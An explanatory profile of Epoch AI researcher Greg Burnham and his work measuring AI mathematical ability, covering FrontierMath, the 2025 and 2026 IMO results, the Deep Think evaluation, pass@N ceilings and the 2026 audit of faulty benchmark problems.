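# Greg Burnham on measuring AI progress through benchmarks and mathematics

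## Greg Burnham's work at Epoch AI and the tests he studies

Greg Burnham is a researcher who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in artificial intelligence. He also writes for its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and outside testers use to compare what AI systems can do. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, gathers results on others from official leaderboards and primary sources, and publishes all the results in one searchable place.

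Most of Burnham's own articles start from a model's published score. He goes through the problems and the model's answers to work out which abilities the score reflects, and whether older models could already do most of the same things. He usually works with mathematics, where a program can often check the answers and the problems range from school exercises to questions no human has solved.

### Career and roles

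*AI in math*, Epoch AI's dated list of its output on the subject, includes several kinds of work by Burnham. He wrote the October 2025 report on Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and newsletter posts on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. In September 2026 he and his colleague Tom Adamczewski announced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 unsolved problems. He also co-hosts podcasts. In *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Epoch AI's January 2026 interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt, he introduced himself as a researcher at the institute. By May 2026, when he was a guest on Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, he was running the benchmarking team.

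In that May podcast, Burnham described some of the work of building benchmarks. He reviews every problem that mathematicians submit to FrontierMath: Open Problems, a separate collection of unsolved research questions, and he said his reviewing limits how fast it can grow. For a benchmark of chess puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the code while Burnham looked at the puzzles and said what was wrong with them.

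The Deep Think evaluation is a formal report, but most of Burnham's other articles appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*. On the newsletter's front page, Epoch describes the posts as shorter and more opinionated than its reports, and says that they reflect their authors' views, which Epoch as a whole does not necessarily endorse. Burnham was therefore giving his own view, not the institute's, when he argued in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary-school students, had revealed little about AI progress.

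In the May 2026 podcast, Burnham said that the one AI paper he had written, "long before Epoch" and around 2019, criticised the benchmarks of the time. He did not give its title, but *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (2020), by Dunietz and colleagues, fits the subject and date. Its second author, Gregory Burnham, was then at the AI company Elemental Cognition and is almost certainly the same person.

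The paper is about reading comprehension tests, in which a program reads a passage and answers questions on it. By 2020 language models matched or beat human scores on several of these tests but still made baffling mistakes. Dunietz and colleagues blamed test designers' practice of looking for hard questions, which they compared to training as a sprinter by picking the toughest-looking exercises in the gym. They argued that a question's difficulty is a poor guide to its usefulness. Instead, they said, a designer should first write down what a reader ought to know after reading the passage, and then test all of it, including things so obvious that people never think to ask about them. For stories, they proposed asking where everything is, what happens in what order, what causes what, and why the characters act as they do.

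They tried this out with 201 multiple-choice questions about two short stories. The stories came from a collection of exam questions on which XLNet, a leading language model of the time, scored about 82%. On the new questions, XLNet scored 37%, compared with 15% for guessing and an average of 96% for two human colleagues. The questions came in groups that asked for the same fact in different words. When a group counted only if every answer in it was right, XLNet's score fell to 20% and the humans' to 93%.

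The experiment was small, with two stories and one model, and its specific finding did not last. Burnham said in 2026 that by roughly the time of GPT-4, models could handle the easier question-answering and language tasks. His complaint about method has held up better. He still thinks a benchmark should test something people care about in its own right, and he still objects to tests built around quirks that trip up current models. His opinion of the field has improved. He recalled that around 2019 it was not clear that benchmarks correlated with anything, but in 2026 he came close to calling the present a golden age of benchmarking.

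### How a score comes about

Even a simple benchmark can be run in different ways. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. Epoch AI's newsletter post *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public programs that run it, which differ in how they word the prompt and in their default "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is. When Epoch's staff varied both for one model, its average score moved between 74% and 80%. This difference is not statistically significant with so few questions. The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1−p)/n), which is 3 percentage points for a score of 77% on 198 questions.

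The choices matter more when a model has to act rather than answer multiple-choice questions. The model then runs inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, a token budget and a way to submit answers. (A token is a word or part of a word, and the budget limits how many the model can read and write.) On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, Epoch AI reported that changing the scaffold alone made a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model. People often take differences that large to mean that one model is better than another.

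According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model taking the FrontierMath test receives a problem and a tool for running Python code, with each run limited to 30 seconds. Everything the model reads and writes counts towards a hard limit of 1,000,000 tokens. If it reaches 660,000 without answering, it must submit an answer in its next message. The answer is a short Python function that returns a number or a mathematical object, which a program compares with the stored solution. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing one earns nothing. The model's reasoning doesn't affect the score.

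Some tasks can't be graded this mechanically. Some benchmarks use a second language model as judge, often with a detailed list of what a good answer must contain, and others use people. On the Epoch AI podcast, Burnham was enthusiastic about grading by programs and by people, but doubtful about the "tempting" middle ground of letting AI make loose qualitative assessments. His favourite example of human grading is the IMO, where judges read full proofs under a procedure that took decades to develop. This grading is slow and expensive, and the IMO produces six problems a year.

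### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark can distinguish between systems only within a limited range of difficulty. As the essay *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a thousand questions of about equal difficulty measure precisely over a narrow range, while a thousand questions of very mixed difficulty cover a wide range with more noise. As systems improve, either kind of benchmark eventually becomes saturated, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them.

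GPQA lasted unusually long as a benchmark. It was created at the end of 2023, before today's reasoning models, and Burnham estimates that models saturated it about two years later. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), he declared its approach obsolete. That approach uses text-only, easily graded tasks that human experts can do in several hours. He still thinks a benchmark is useful even if it is saturated on the day it comes out, because it measures an improvement in AI that people had only vaguely sensed.

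Benchmarks can also be contaminated. If test questions or their solutions leak into a model's training data, the model may be remembering an answer when it appears to be working one out. Burnham treats this as a reason to discount a model's successes, but not its failures. In Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, he used two olympiad problems that were public before the model's training cutoff. He noted that a correct solution would have shown only that the model could reproduce known results, but a failure would still be evidence of its limits.

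One remedy is to test on material newer than the model. *AI did well on the 2025 AIME* did this with an American school contest that has short numerical answers. Models did about as well on the 2025 exam as on the 2024 one, which eased the worry that the earlier scores came from memory. The other remedy is to write new problems and keep them secret. Secrecy does less against what Burnham called "benchmaxxing" in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), where a developer prioritizes high scores even though its models lag at the abilities the benchmarks are meant to measure. A developer can do that without seeing a test question, by training heavily on tasks of the same type.

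### FrontierMath Tiers 1–4

FrontierMath was an attempt to solve both problems with mathematics that was far too hard for the models of the day and almost all unpublished. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson announced the benchmark in *FrontierMath* (November 2024), after working with more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. One published sample is to find a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular structure, and others come from number theory. None of the six leading models tested at launch solved more than 2% of the benchmark.

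By October 2025, Epoch AI had 350 problems in the set. The 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 ranged from advanced undergraduate work to early-career research, and Tier 4 had 50 exceptionally hard research-level problems. Only 12 problems were public, as samples.

Automatic grading requires short answers, which are easier to guess. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore asked for "guessproof" problems, whose answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects. Reviewers checked that the chance of guessing each answer without doing the mathematics was no more than 1%. Even without guessing blindly, a model can avoid a proof by computing the first few cases, spotting a pattern and extrapolating. Burnham watched Deep Think do this on a variant of one of the public sample problems, though he added that the real problems are designed to resist it. A correct FrontierMath answer is good evidence that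 a model found the right result, but weaker evidence that it could have justified that result.

The problems turned out to be less reliable than first thought. In a second review of a random subsample in 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in about one problem in twenty. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. That June, it released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, repairing 135 and removing 12. If the stored solution to a problem is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly scores zero on it. The scores from 2025 are therefore probably too low, and small differences between models from that year deserve little weight.

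The benchmark's funding caused more controversy than its errors. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but the public did not learn this until December 2024, when the company unveiled its o3 model. o3 scored just over 25% on the benchmark, while earlier models, including OpenAI's, had scored less than 2%. According to Fortune (2025), an Epoch contractor then complained online that contributing mathematicians had not been told about the funding, and Tamay Besiroglu, the institute's associate director, apologised.

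Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch may test any model on them and publish the results, but needs written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before the November launch but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Nothing in the contract prevented Epoch from telling contributors that the sponsor was an AI company, but many of them did not know.

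As a safeguard, Epoch was to give OpenAI the questions but not the solutions for 50 problems. Epoch was still finalising this set when it described it, so the set could not have served as a check on o3's original score. According to Epoch AI, by October 2025 OpenAI had the statements and solutions of 247 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 30 of the 50 in Tier 4. Most other developers had only the twelve public samples.

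This arrangement allows a direct test for contamination. If OpenAI's models had learned the solutions OpenAI holds, they should do better on those problems than on the rest. In a note to the Deep Think report, Burnham wrote that Epoch had seen no statistically significant difference in how OpenAI's models performed on the held-out problems and the others.

That is reassuring about gross cheating, but the comparison could miss a modest advantage. In Tiers 1–3, it compares 53 problems with 247. For a model that solves about a quarter of them, the standard error of the difference is between six and seven percentage points, so the gap on a single run would have to reach about 13 points to be significant. Tier 4 compares only 20 problems with 30, and for a model that solves a tenth of them, the threshold is about 17 points. The test would also miss any benefit OpenAI got from studying 277 FrontierMath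 problems and training its models on similar material, because that would raise scores equally on both sets of problems.

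## The 2025 Math Olympiad and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

No AI system could have memorised the problems of the 2025 IMO, because nobody outside the contest saw them before July. Contestants had four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two days. Graders give each proof up to seven points and are sparing with partial credit. A correct final answer without a proof earns at most one point. Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved the same five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. Dawn reported that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score and called its solutions "astonishing in many respects".

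Burnham thought people could learn little about AI progress from the medals. He blamed bad luck with the problems, since five were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve and the sixth was far harder than any they had solved.

### His forecasts and the outcome

Before the contest, Burnham published forecasts in Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. In it, he warned that a medal is a poor measure of an AI system, because the score needed to win one depends on how well the human contestants do, and people and machines find different problems hard.

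Burnham's reference point was AlphaProof, a specialised Google system that writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. At the 2024 IMO it solved three problems and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth, with Google letting both systems run for days. One of AlphaProof's three was problem 6, which almost no human solved. The official marking guide has seven solutions to that problem, all of which build up general properties of a function. AlphaProof instead applied the given condition repeatedly, which amounted to a long case-by-case analysis. It failed on the two combinatorics problems, where Burnham saw no way to "grind it out". He concluded that AI systems still lacked creativity, by which he meant coming up with something new instead of applying background knowledge.

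For 2025, Burnham gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of winning gold, almost all of it through more grinding. He gave a 60% chance that a language model would solve three problems, but only a 5% chance that one would find a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, which are usually the hardest.

Google won its medal with a language model, so Burnham's AlphaProof forecast was never directly tested, though a similar system from the company Harmonic solved five problems. He was too pessimistic about language models. They also solved five problems, including problem 3, so an outcome he had given a 5% chance happened. He could defend that forecast only by arguing that problem 3 was unusually easy that year, and he needed evidence for this other than the AI results.

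### How hard the problems were

He took it from Evan Chen, coach of the US team, who rates olympiad problems on his Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS). Ratings go up in steps of five from 5, very easy, to 50, "brutal". In *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, Chen (2025) puts 25 at the centre, as the lowest rating at which members of top teams might conceivably struggle.

| Problem | MOHS | Subject | Burnham's view of the AI solutions |
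|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Combinatorics, geometry | Struggled with the geometry, got through with algebra |
| 2 | 20 | Geometry | Ground through it |
| 3 | 25 | Number theory | Took the same direct route as humans |
| 4 | 15 | Number theory | Took the same direct route as humans |
| 5 | 15 | Algebra | Took the same direct route as humans |
| 6 | 50 | Combinatorics | Wrong final answer |

An IMO usually has two hard problems, but the 2025 IMO had five problems rated 25 or lower, which had happened only once before since 2000. Chen had given a 50 only twice before in that period. AI systems had already solved problems rated above 25. The problem 6 that AlphaProof solved was rated 40, and in May 2025 Google announced that an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the USAMO, the American national olympiad.

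Chen has misgivings about the scale. Writing as vEnhance (2024) in *MOHS was a mistake*, he called difficulty "obviously subjective" and told advanced students to stop using the ratings, which had set off endless arguments. But the contest results support the view that problem 6 was much harder than the other five. At least 16% of contestants solved each of the five problems that the AI systems solved. Only six of 630 solved problem 6, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The comparison between the USAMO problem and problem 3 is less certain, because the USAMO problem was rated only one step harder and Chen distrusts such fine distinctions.

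Another difficulty, which Burnham had pointed out himself, is that these ratings measure how hard problems are for people. The independent testing project MathArena gave the 2025 problems to models that were already public. Each model wrote 32 answers to a problem, picked the best by judging them against each other in a knockout tournament, and submitted the winner to human graders. MathArena did this four times. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned full marks on problem 3, the hardest of the five by Chen's rating, in two of its four submissions. No public model solved problem 1, the easiest. So the experimental models solved at least one problem that public models had not, a difference that the MOHS ratings don't show.

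Burnham answered that the public models were already close. Lin Yang, a professor at UCLA, reported getting all five solutions out of Gemini 2.5 Pro with only prompts and a scaffold. Burnham hadn't checked this in depth but found it plausible.

### Human and AI proofs

Burnham also read the proofs. In Problem 1, n straight lines must cover a triangular array of points with n points along each side. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle, and the task is to find how many of the lines can be sunny.

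The key step is showing that when n is 4 or more, one of the lines has to run along a side of the triangle. The triangle's edge has 3(n−1) points, and a line that doesn't run along a side can hit at most two of them. If no line ran along a side, the n lines would cover at most 2n edge points, which is too few. A line along a side isn't sunny, so removing it and the points on it leaves the same puzzle with n−1 lines and the same number of sunny ones. Repeating this brings every case down to n = 3, which is small enough to check by hand.

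Chen's reference solution makes the reduction in one sentence, while Google's and OpenAI's models both used paragraphs of algebra to prove it. Burnham thought the models couldn't "see" that removing a side leaves a similar triangle, and guessed that they had just needed more thinking time to find a way around this.

Problem 3 gave them no such trouble. It concerns functions f from positive integers to positive integers for which f(a) always divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a). The task is to find the smallest c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every such function. The obvious thing to do is to plug in numbers:

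- Setting a and b both equal to n shows that f(n) divides nⁿ.
- Trying primes shows that either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p.
- In the second case, suppose an odd prime r divides f(n). Setting a = n and b = r shows that r divides rⁿ − 1, which is impossible. So f(n) is always a power of 2.
- A further argument shows that f(n) is at most 4n, and an example reaches that bound, so c = 4.

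The models' proofs follow this route with small variations. OpenAI's is oddly telegraphic in style, but Burnham found its logic perfectly human.

The task in Problem 6 is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can be laid on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. Leaving a diagonal uncovered takes 4,048 tiles. The minimum is 2,112, which no language model found or proved. Burnham would have learned more from a somewhat easier problem of the same kind.

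Burnham did credit the models with one real accomplishment, reliability. Each had a single submission and solved five problems without a logical gap. No program can check a proof written in ordinary language, but mathematicians have well-developed standards for judging one. Burnham thought success here mattered for other fields where experts "know it when they see it". I would give this concession more weight than he does in his headline. A mathematician can do little with proofs that are right only some of the time, and when the 2025 USAMO took place in March, no model did well at first.

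### The Deep Think evaluation

Google later released a public version of Deep Think, which it called a "variation" of the gold-medal model, and commissioned Epoch AI to evaluate its mathematical ability. Epoch kept editorial control over the evaluation. Deep Think works on several candidate solutions in parallel before it answers. According to Google's statement, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the contest version had extra help from a collection of high-quality solutions and some general hints on IMO problems. Google graded the public version at 61% on the 2025 IMO, enough for bronze.

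Outside testers could reach the model only through the Gemini app, so four evaluators pasted in all 350 FrontierMath problems by hand over several days. They saved each answer and took a screenshot to prove that Deep Think mode was on. If the model didn't respond, they tried again up to ten times, and nine problems never got a response. The evaluators also accepted nine answers that were clearly right but in the wrong format.

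Deep Think scored 29% on Tiers 1–3 and 10% on Tier 4, both records at the time. The Tier 4 score represents five solved problems. The comparison with other models is also imperfect because the app gave Deep Think web search and code execution, while Epoch's usual scaffold provided only Python.

To explain the score, Burnham used ratings that the problem writers had given when they wrote Tiers 1–3. They had rated each problem from 1 to 5 on how much background knowledge, precise execution and creativity it required. Deep Think's success had a correlation of −0.22 with the background rating, −0.24 with the precision rating and −0.09 with the creativity rating, though the creativity correlation was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07). Burnham concluded that better knowledge of mathematics and more accurate computation best explained Deep Think's progress.

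The numbers only modestly support this. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, which is about 5% for background, 6% for precision and less than 1% for creativity. With around 300 problems, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.06, so even the gap between background and creativity could partly be due to chance. The correlations also describe only which problems were hard for Deep Think. Showing what it had become better at would require a comparison with earlier models.

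A weak link with creativity might even mean that creative problems gave Deep Think little trouble. Another explanation, from Epoch AI's report, is that knowledge can substitute for creativity, since someone who knows the right result doesn't have to invent it. One FrontierMath contributor believed that a formula his problem relied on appeared nowhere in the literature, until a model found it in slides he had written and forgotten. Burnham's reading is therefore plausible, but cases like this one support it more than the correlations do.

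Two mathematicians then tried the model on their own work. Paata Ivanisvili gave it eight problems from his research. In six, it cited work that didn't exist or didn't contain the result it claimed, and once it credited a false counterexample to two of his collaborators. He found GPT-5 Pro much better about this. Still, Deep Think often quickly spotted the real obstacle in an argument.

Dan Romik had better luck with references. Deep Think wrote him a survey of a famous open problem whose citations appeared accurate, including a recent paper he hadn't known about, but it had no original ideas for solving the problem. It also found a logical error in his graduate textbook, though it raised many false alarms. He devised two hard problems, and it solved the one that required recognising known techniques but failed the one he thought needed more original thinking. An older and weaker model, o3-mini,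 had solved that second problem, so Deep Think's failure is doubtful evidence of a general limit.

### Geometry and the snail

Geometry was the one area where Burnham saw Deep Think reason differently from other models. A problem from the 2025 AIME rotates the parabola y = x² − 4 by 60° about the origin and asks where the two curves cross in the fourth quadrant. In Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, which xAI commissioned, Burnham described how Grok 4 and other models wrote out the equation of the rotated curve, substituted one equation into the other, and solved the resulting quartic. Because the parabola is symmetric, this rotation has the same effect as a reflection in the line y = −√3x. The crossing point lies on that line, so finding it requires solving only a quadratic. Deep Think used a similar shortcut, starting from the fact that a rotation preserves distance from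 the origin. Burnham suspected that Google had trained Deep Think on data from the company's specialised geometry system, in which case the improvement might not extend much beyond geometry.

To test creativity, he used a problem from the 2024 IMO that AlphaProof had failed to solve. Turbo the snail has to cross a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns, from the top row to the bottom. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. When Turbo hits a monster, he goes back to the top row, but he remembers where the monster was. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees he can get across.

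Going straight down each column in turn could take 2,023 attempts, but the answer is 3. Two attempts aren't enough, because the first cell Turbo enters in row 2 may hold a monster, and so may the first cell he enters in row 3 on his next attempt. He has to enter row 3 from a safe cell directly above, so the second monster would be in a different column from the first.

Turbo can always succeed within three attempts. He spends the first walking along row 2 until he finds its monster, and what he does next depends on where the monster is.

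If the monster isn't at either end of the row, he aims for the cell directly beneath it. That cell and everything below it are safe, because each column has at most one monster. He can reach that cell by going around the monster on the left or on the right. Row 3 has only one monster, so at most one of these routes is blocked, and he has two attempts left.

If the monster is at one end of its row, say the left, Turbo starts in the second column and goes down in a staircase, alternating one step down and one step right. He either reaches the bottom or hits a monster in a lower row. If he hits one, he follows the same staircase to the row above it, then steps down into the monster's row to the left of it. The rest of that row is safe, so he walks along it to the first column and then straight down, since that column's only monster is above him.

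Burnham's team posed this problem to Deep Think ten times. It gave the correct answer, 3, in four tries and 2,022 in four others. Its reasoning for the correct answer was invalid each time. It sent Turbo down two adjacent columns to find their monsters, then argued abstractly that some third attempt must succeed, without saying which. If the two monsters are diagonal neighbours, Turbo may not be able to pass between them, and the plan fails. Deep Think would have scored 40% on a test that checked only final answers, although it never solved the problem. Grok 4 had also failed all ten of its tries, several times reaching the correct answer with the same flawed plan.

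Deep Think also failed all ten tries at the 2024 problem 6 that AlphaProof had solved. Nine times it gave the wrong value for the constant. On the tenth try it found an example that reached the right value, then made up a result instead of proving that no higher value was possible. These were only two problems, though, and the model was weaker than the one that won gold.

### The 2026 olympiad

GMA News reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores for their AI systems at the July 2026 IMO. Xiaohongshu said that the organisers had graded its solutions. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four other leading models and reported that each scored 42 out of 42.

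Anthropic reported that in its own test, Claude Opus 5 wrote four proofs for each problem without tools, and a panel of three AI models accepted all 24. Human experts then graded one proof per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each full marks.

The gold-medal cutoff fell from 35 points to 29, and only seven of 666 human contestants had perfect scores, so an easy set of problems doesn't explain these results. The limit Burnham described on hard contest proofs therefore lasted about a year. He had half expected this, writing before the 2025 contest that a creative solution, or a solution to problem 3 or 6, might come "next year".

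Creativity is harder to judge from scores, since AlphaProof had already shown that a system can solve a very hard problem by brute force. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports on a later test of research-level proofs, in which the models were especially good at finding obscure references. That fits Burnham's view that they rely heavily on knowledge. This reliance has limited them less than he thought in 2025, because AI systems have since solved open research problems too.

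## FrontierMath, from repeated attempts to unsolved problems

Deep Think's 29% was the best score any model had achieved on a single run of FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 in October 2025. That month, in Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Burnham asked how many of the problems at least one model had solved at least once. He reasoned that if current models can come up with the right ideas for a problem at all, future models will probably solve it reliably. This reasoning holds only if lucky guesses are rare, as they are on FrontierMath's "guessproof" problems.

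### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

The usual measure for repeated attempts is pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N tries. If the model has probability q of solving a problem on each try, it has probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ of solving it at least once. Averaging this over all the problems gives the expected pass@N. A problem with q = 0 adds nothing to this average, however large N is.

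Some earlier experiments had found that pass@N grows in proportion to the logarithm of N. If so, each doubling of the number of tries adds the same number of percentage points, and a model would solve everything with enough tries. Burnham tested whether FrontierMath was that close to saturation by making 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, with ten times the usual token budget. He also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI had carried out and Epoch had graded.

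| Tries (N) | GPT-5 pass@N | Gain from doubling | ChatGPT Agent pass@N | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | | |

Each time the number of tries doubled, GPT-5's gain shrank by about one percentage point. If that continued, going from 32 tries to 64 would add half a point and further doublings would add nothing. Burnham therefore guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50%, though he couldn't rule out that its score would keep rising very slowly forever.

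As a check, he picked ten problems at random from the 125 that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each. It solved none of them. A random ten would include no solvable problems only about one time in twenty if GPT-5 could solve a quarter of the 125 with that many tries, but about a third of the time if it could solve only a dozen. Burnham concluded only that a large number of solvable problems was unlikely.

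He also pointed out that failures alone don't show whether a problem is impossible or just very hard. If a model gets each of a problem's k steps right with probability p, it solves the whole problem with probability pᵏ. With ten steps at even odds, that is 1 in 1,024, and the model needs about 709 tries for a 50% chance of at least one success. GPT-5 had 132 tries at each of the ten problems, which would have given it only a 12% chance of solving such a problem. Burnham said he would still count a problem like this as "within reach", so more problems may have met his definition than his curves suggest.

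### The 70% ceiling

Burnham then pooled all 127 of Epoch's runs and called the result "pass@the-kitchen-sink". Together, the models had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%.

Different models mostly solved the same problems. Burnham sorted the runs into six groups. Of the 165 problems, 140 were solved by at least two groups. GPT-5's 32 runs added one problem that no other model had solved. ChatGPT Agent added 14, which Burnham attributed to its web search tool, since some FrontierMath problems depend on adapting obscure results.

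On Epoch AI's January 2026 podcast, the mathematician Daniel Litt contrasted this overlap with the much greater variety among human mathematicians. He noted that each problem in benchmarks like this one had been solved by at least one person, so the human score by the kitchen-sink standard is 100%, apart from any faulty problems. This score is a poor guide to how one mathematician would do, because the problems come from many specialised fields.

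To estimate where the pooled score would level off, Burnham added three figures:

- The models had already solved 57%.
- Unlimited further tries by GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent might add 7 points. Almost all of this comes from ChatGPT Agent, whose last gain of 4 points would be followed by gains of 3, 2 and 1.
- Unlimited further tries by all the other models might add 6 points. He had no curve for these models, so he assumed they had as much left to give as ChatGPT Agent.

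The total is 70%, which adds up the extra problems as if none overlapped and so pushes the estimate up. The 6 points for the other models, about 17 problems, also look generous, because in all their existing runs those models had solved only 13 problems that neither GPT-5 nor ChatGPT Agent had. Burnham subtracted 10 points from the remaining 30% for problems with errors in them, which left 20% of FrontierMath probably out of reach for the models of the time.

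### Reliability or new capability

Epoch AI had separately projected that the best score would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. Burnham found this believable, because a model that reliably solved everything in the 57% would already be most of the way there. He suggested looking at where the gains came from once a model reached 70%. They would show only an improvement in reliability if they all came from problems that some model had already solved, but a meaningful advance in capability if many came from problems that no model had ever solved.

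This is more informative than the score alone, but his own example shows that the two can be hard to separate. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 50% to 90%, its chance of solving a ten-step problem rises from 1 in 1,024 to about 35%. A problem that no model had solved in hundreds of tries could become fairly easy just because a new model makes fewer slips.

### The 2026 audit

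The 10% allowance for faulty problems turned out to be much too small. Burnham had thought it cautious because Epoch had estimated an error rate of 7% when it released FrontierMath and knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems. In the June 2026 audit, Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed another 5.

A faulty problem can produce the levelling-off that Burnham observed, because more tries don't help if the stored answer is wrong, however good the model is. Not every error has this effect, but Epoch AI's review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the 290 problems, or about 97. If all of those were among the 125 unsolved problems, only about 28 sound problems would have been left unsolved, or about 10% of the set, and seven or eight of the ten problems that Burnham retried would probably have been faulty.

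That is the extreme case, since models may have matched the stored answer on some faulty problems. Still, the audit leaves little basis for claiming that 20% of FrontierMath was beyond the models. The 70% ceiling may have been about right for scores on the old version, but partly because of errors in the answer key.

The audit also makes Epoch's projection harder to check. The corrected set came out on 12 June 2026, less than three weeks before the end of the period in which Epoch had expected a score of 70%, and scores on the old and new sets aren't directly comparable. The models had still improved a great deal by then. On Epoch AI's May podcast, the host, Anson Ho, put the pessimists' case to Burnham by describing benchmarks like FrontierMath as close to saturation after one or two years.

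A broader objection to FrontierMath is that outsiders can't tell what its scores mean. They can see only twelve problems, and the rest vary widely in how much knowledge and insight they need. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model had solved 32% of the problems with a Python tool, while Epoch measured 11% with its own scaffold. Yet no public model did well at first on the proofs in the March 2025 USAMO. A reader who saw the FrontierMath score rise to 60% couldn't know whether models had improved at mathematics or had solved more of the unexpectedly easy problems. Burnham's method of tracking which problems are newly solved would help, but it requires access to the private results.

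### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Unsolved problems can be made public because nobody has an answer to leak. In January 2026 Epoch AI released 14 of them as FrontierMath: Open Problems. By then AI systems had solved a few of the many problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it was hard to tell how much those problems mattered or how seriously anyone had tried to solve them. Epoch wanted mathematicians to judge the importance of each problem before an AI solved it.

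FrontierMath: Open Problems sorts its problems into four levels, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough", which means a result that the typical mathematician in any field would want to know about. The mathematicians who contributed the first 14 problems guessed how long the person best suited to each one would need, working full time, to have an even chance of solving it. The shortest guess was one to four weeks, and the longest was three to ten years. The mathematicians warned that these guesses might be no better than noise.

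Each problem has its own checking program, called a verifier. One problem asks for a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have the pattern of symmetries known as M₂₃. A computer can quickly check whether a given polynomial qualifies, but no known method could find one. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch runs leading models four times on each problem, with web search, a command line and up to one million output tokens per run. Once a mathematician has confirmed a solution, Epoch counts it in its headline chart and retires the problem, so models don't get percentage scores.

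The need for a verifier excludes most of mathematics, since a program of this kind can check an example but not a general proof. It also means that some problems may have no solution. Epoch roughly estimates that between 10% and 40% are unsolvable, so the highest achievable score on this benchmark is also unknown.

GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first AI solution when prompted by two users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes the problem as a 2019 conjecture that its two authors had tried several times to prove. Epoch then found that three other models could solve it at least some of the time. In July, Epoch removed the problem from the benchmark because, in hindsight, it wasn't notable enough. Epoch also removed two problems whose verifiers might have rejected correct solutions.

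By the end of that month the benchmark had grown to 50 problems, and AI had solved three, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). More important problems were solved in August. An Anthropic researcher reported a solution to the Hadamard problem, which asks for a 668 × 668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. The researcher credited three people and Claude, and Epoch provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI.

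The number of problems counted as solved by AI depends partly on how Epoch assigns credit. A team using AI solved the M₂₃ problem, which Epoch had classed as a major advance. One team member said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch first counted this as a human solution. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people probably wouldn't have solved without AI, and suggested treating them as AI solutions in analyses that need a yes or no.

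### FrontierMath Erdős

In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (1 September 2026), Burnham and Adamczewski announced a second benchmark of unsolved problems. They complained that the most impressive AI results had come from inside AI companies, which disclosed little about how they got them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites a similar complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao that companies announce their successes but not their failures, so nobody else can work out a success rate.

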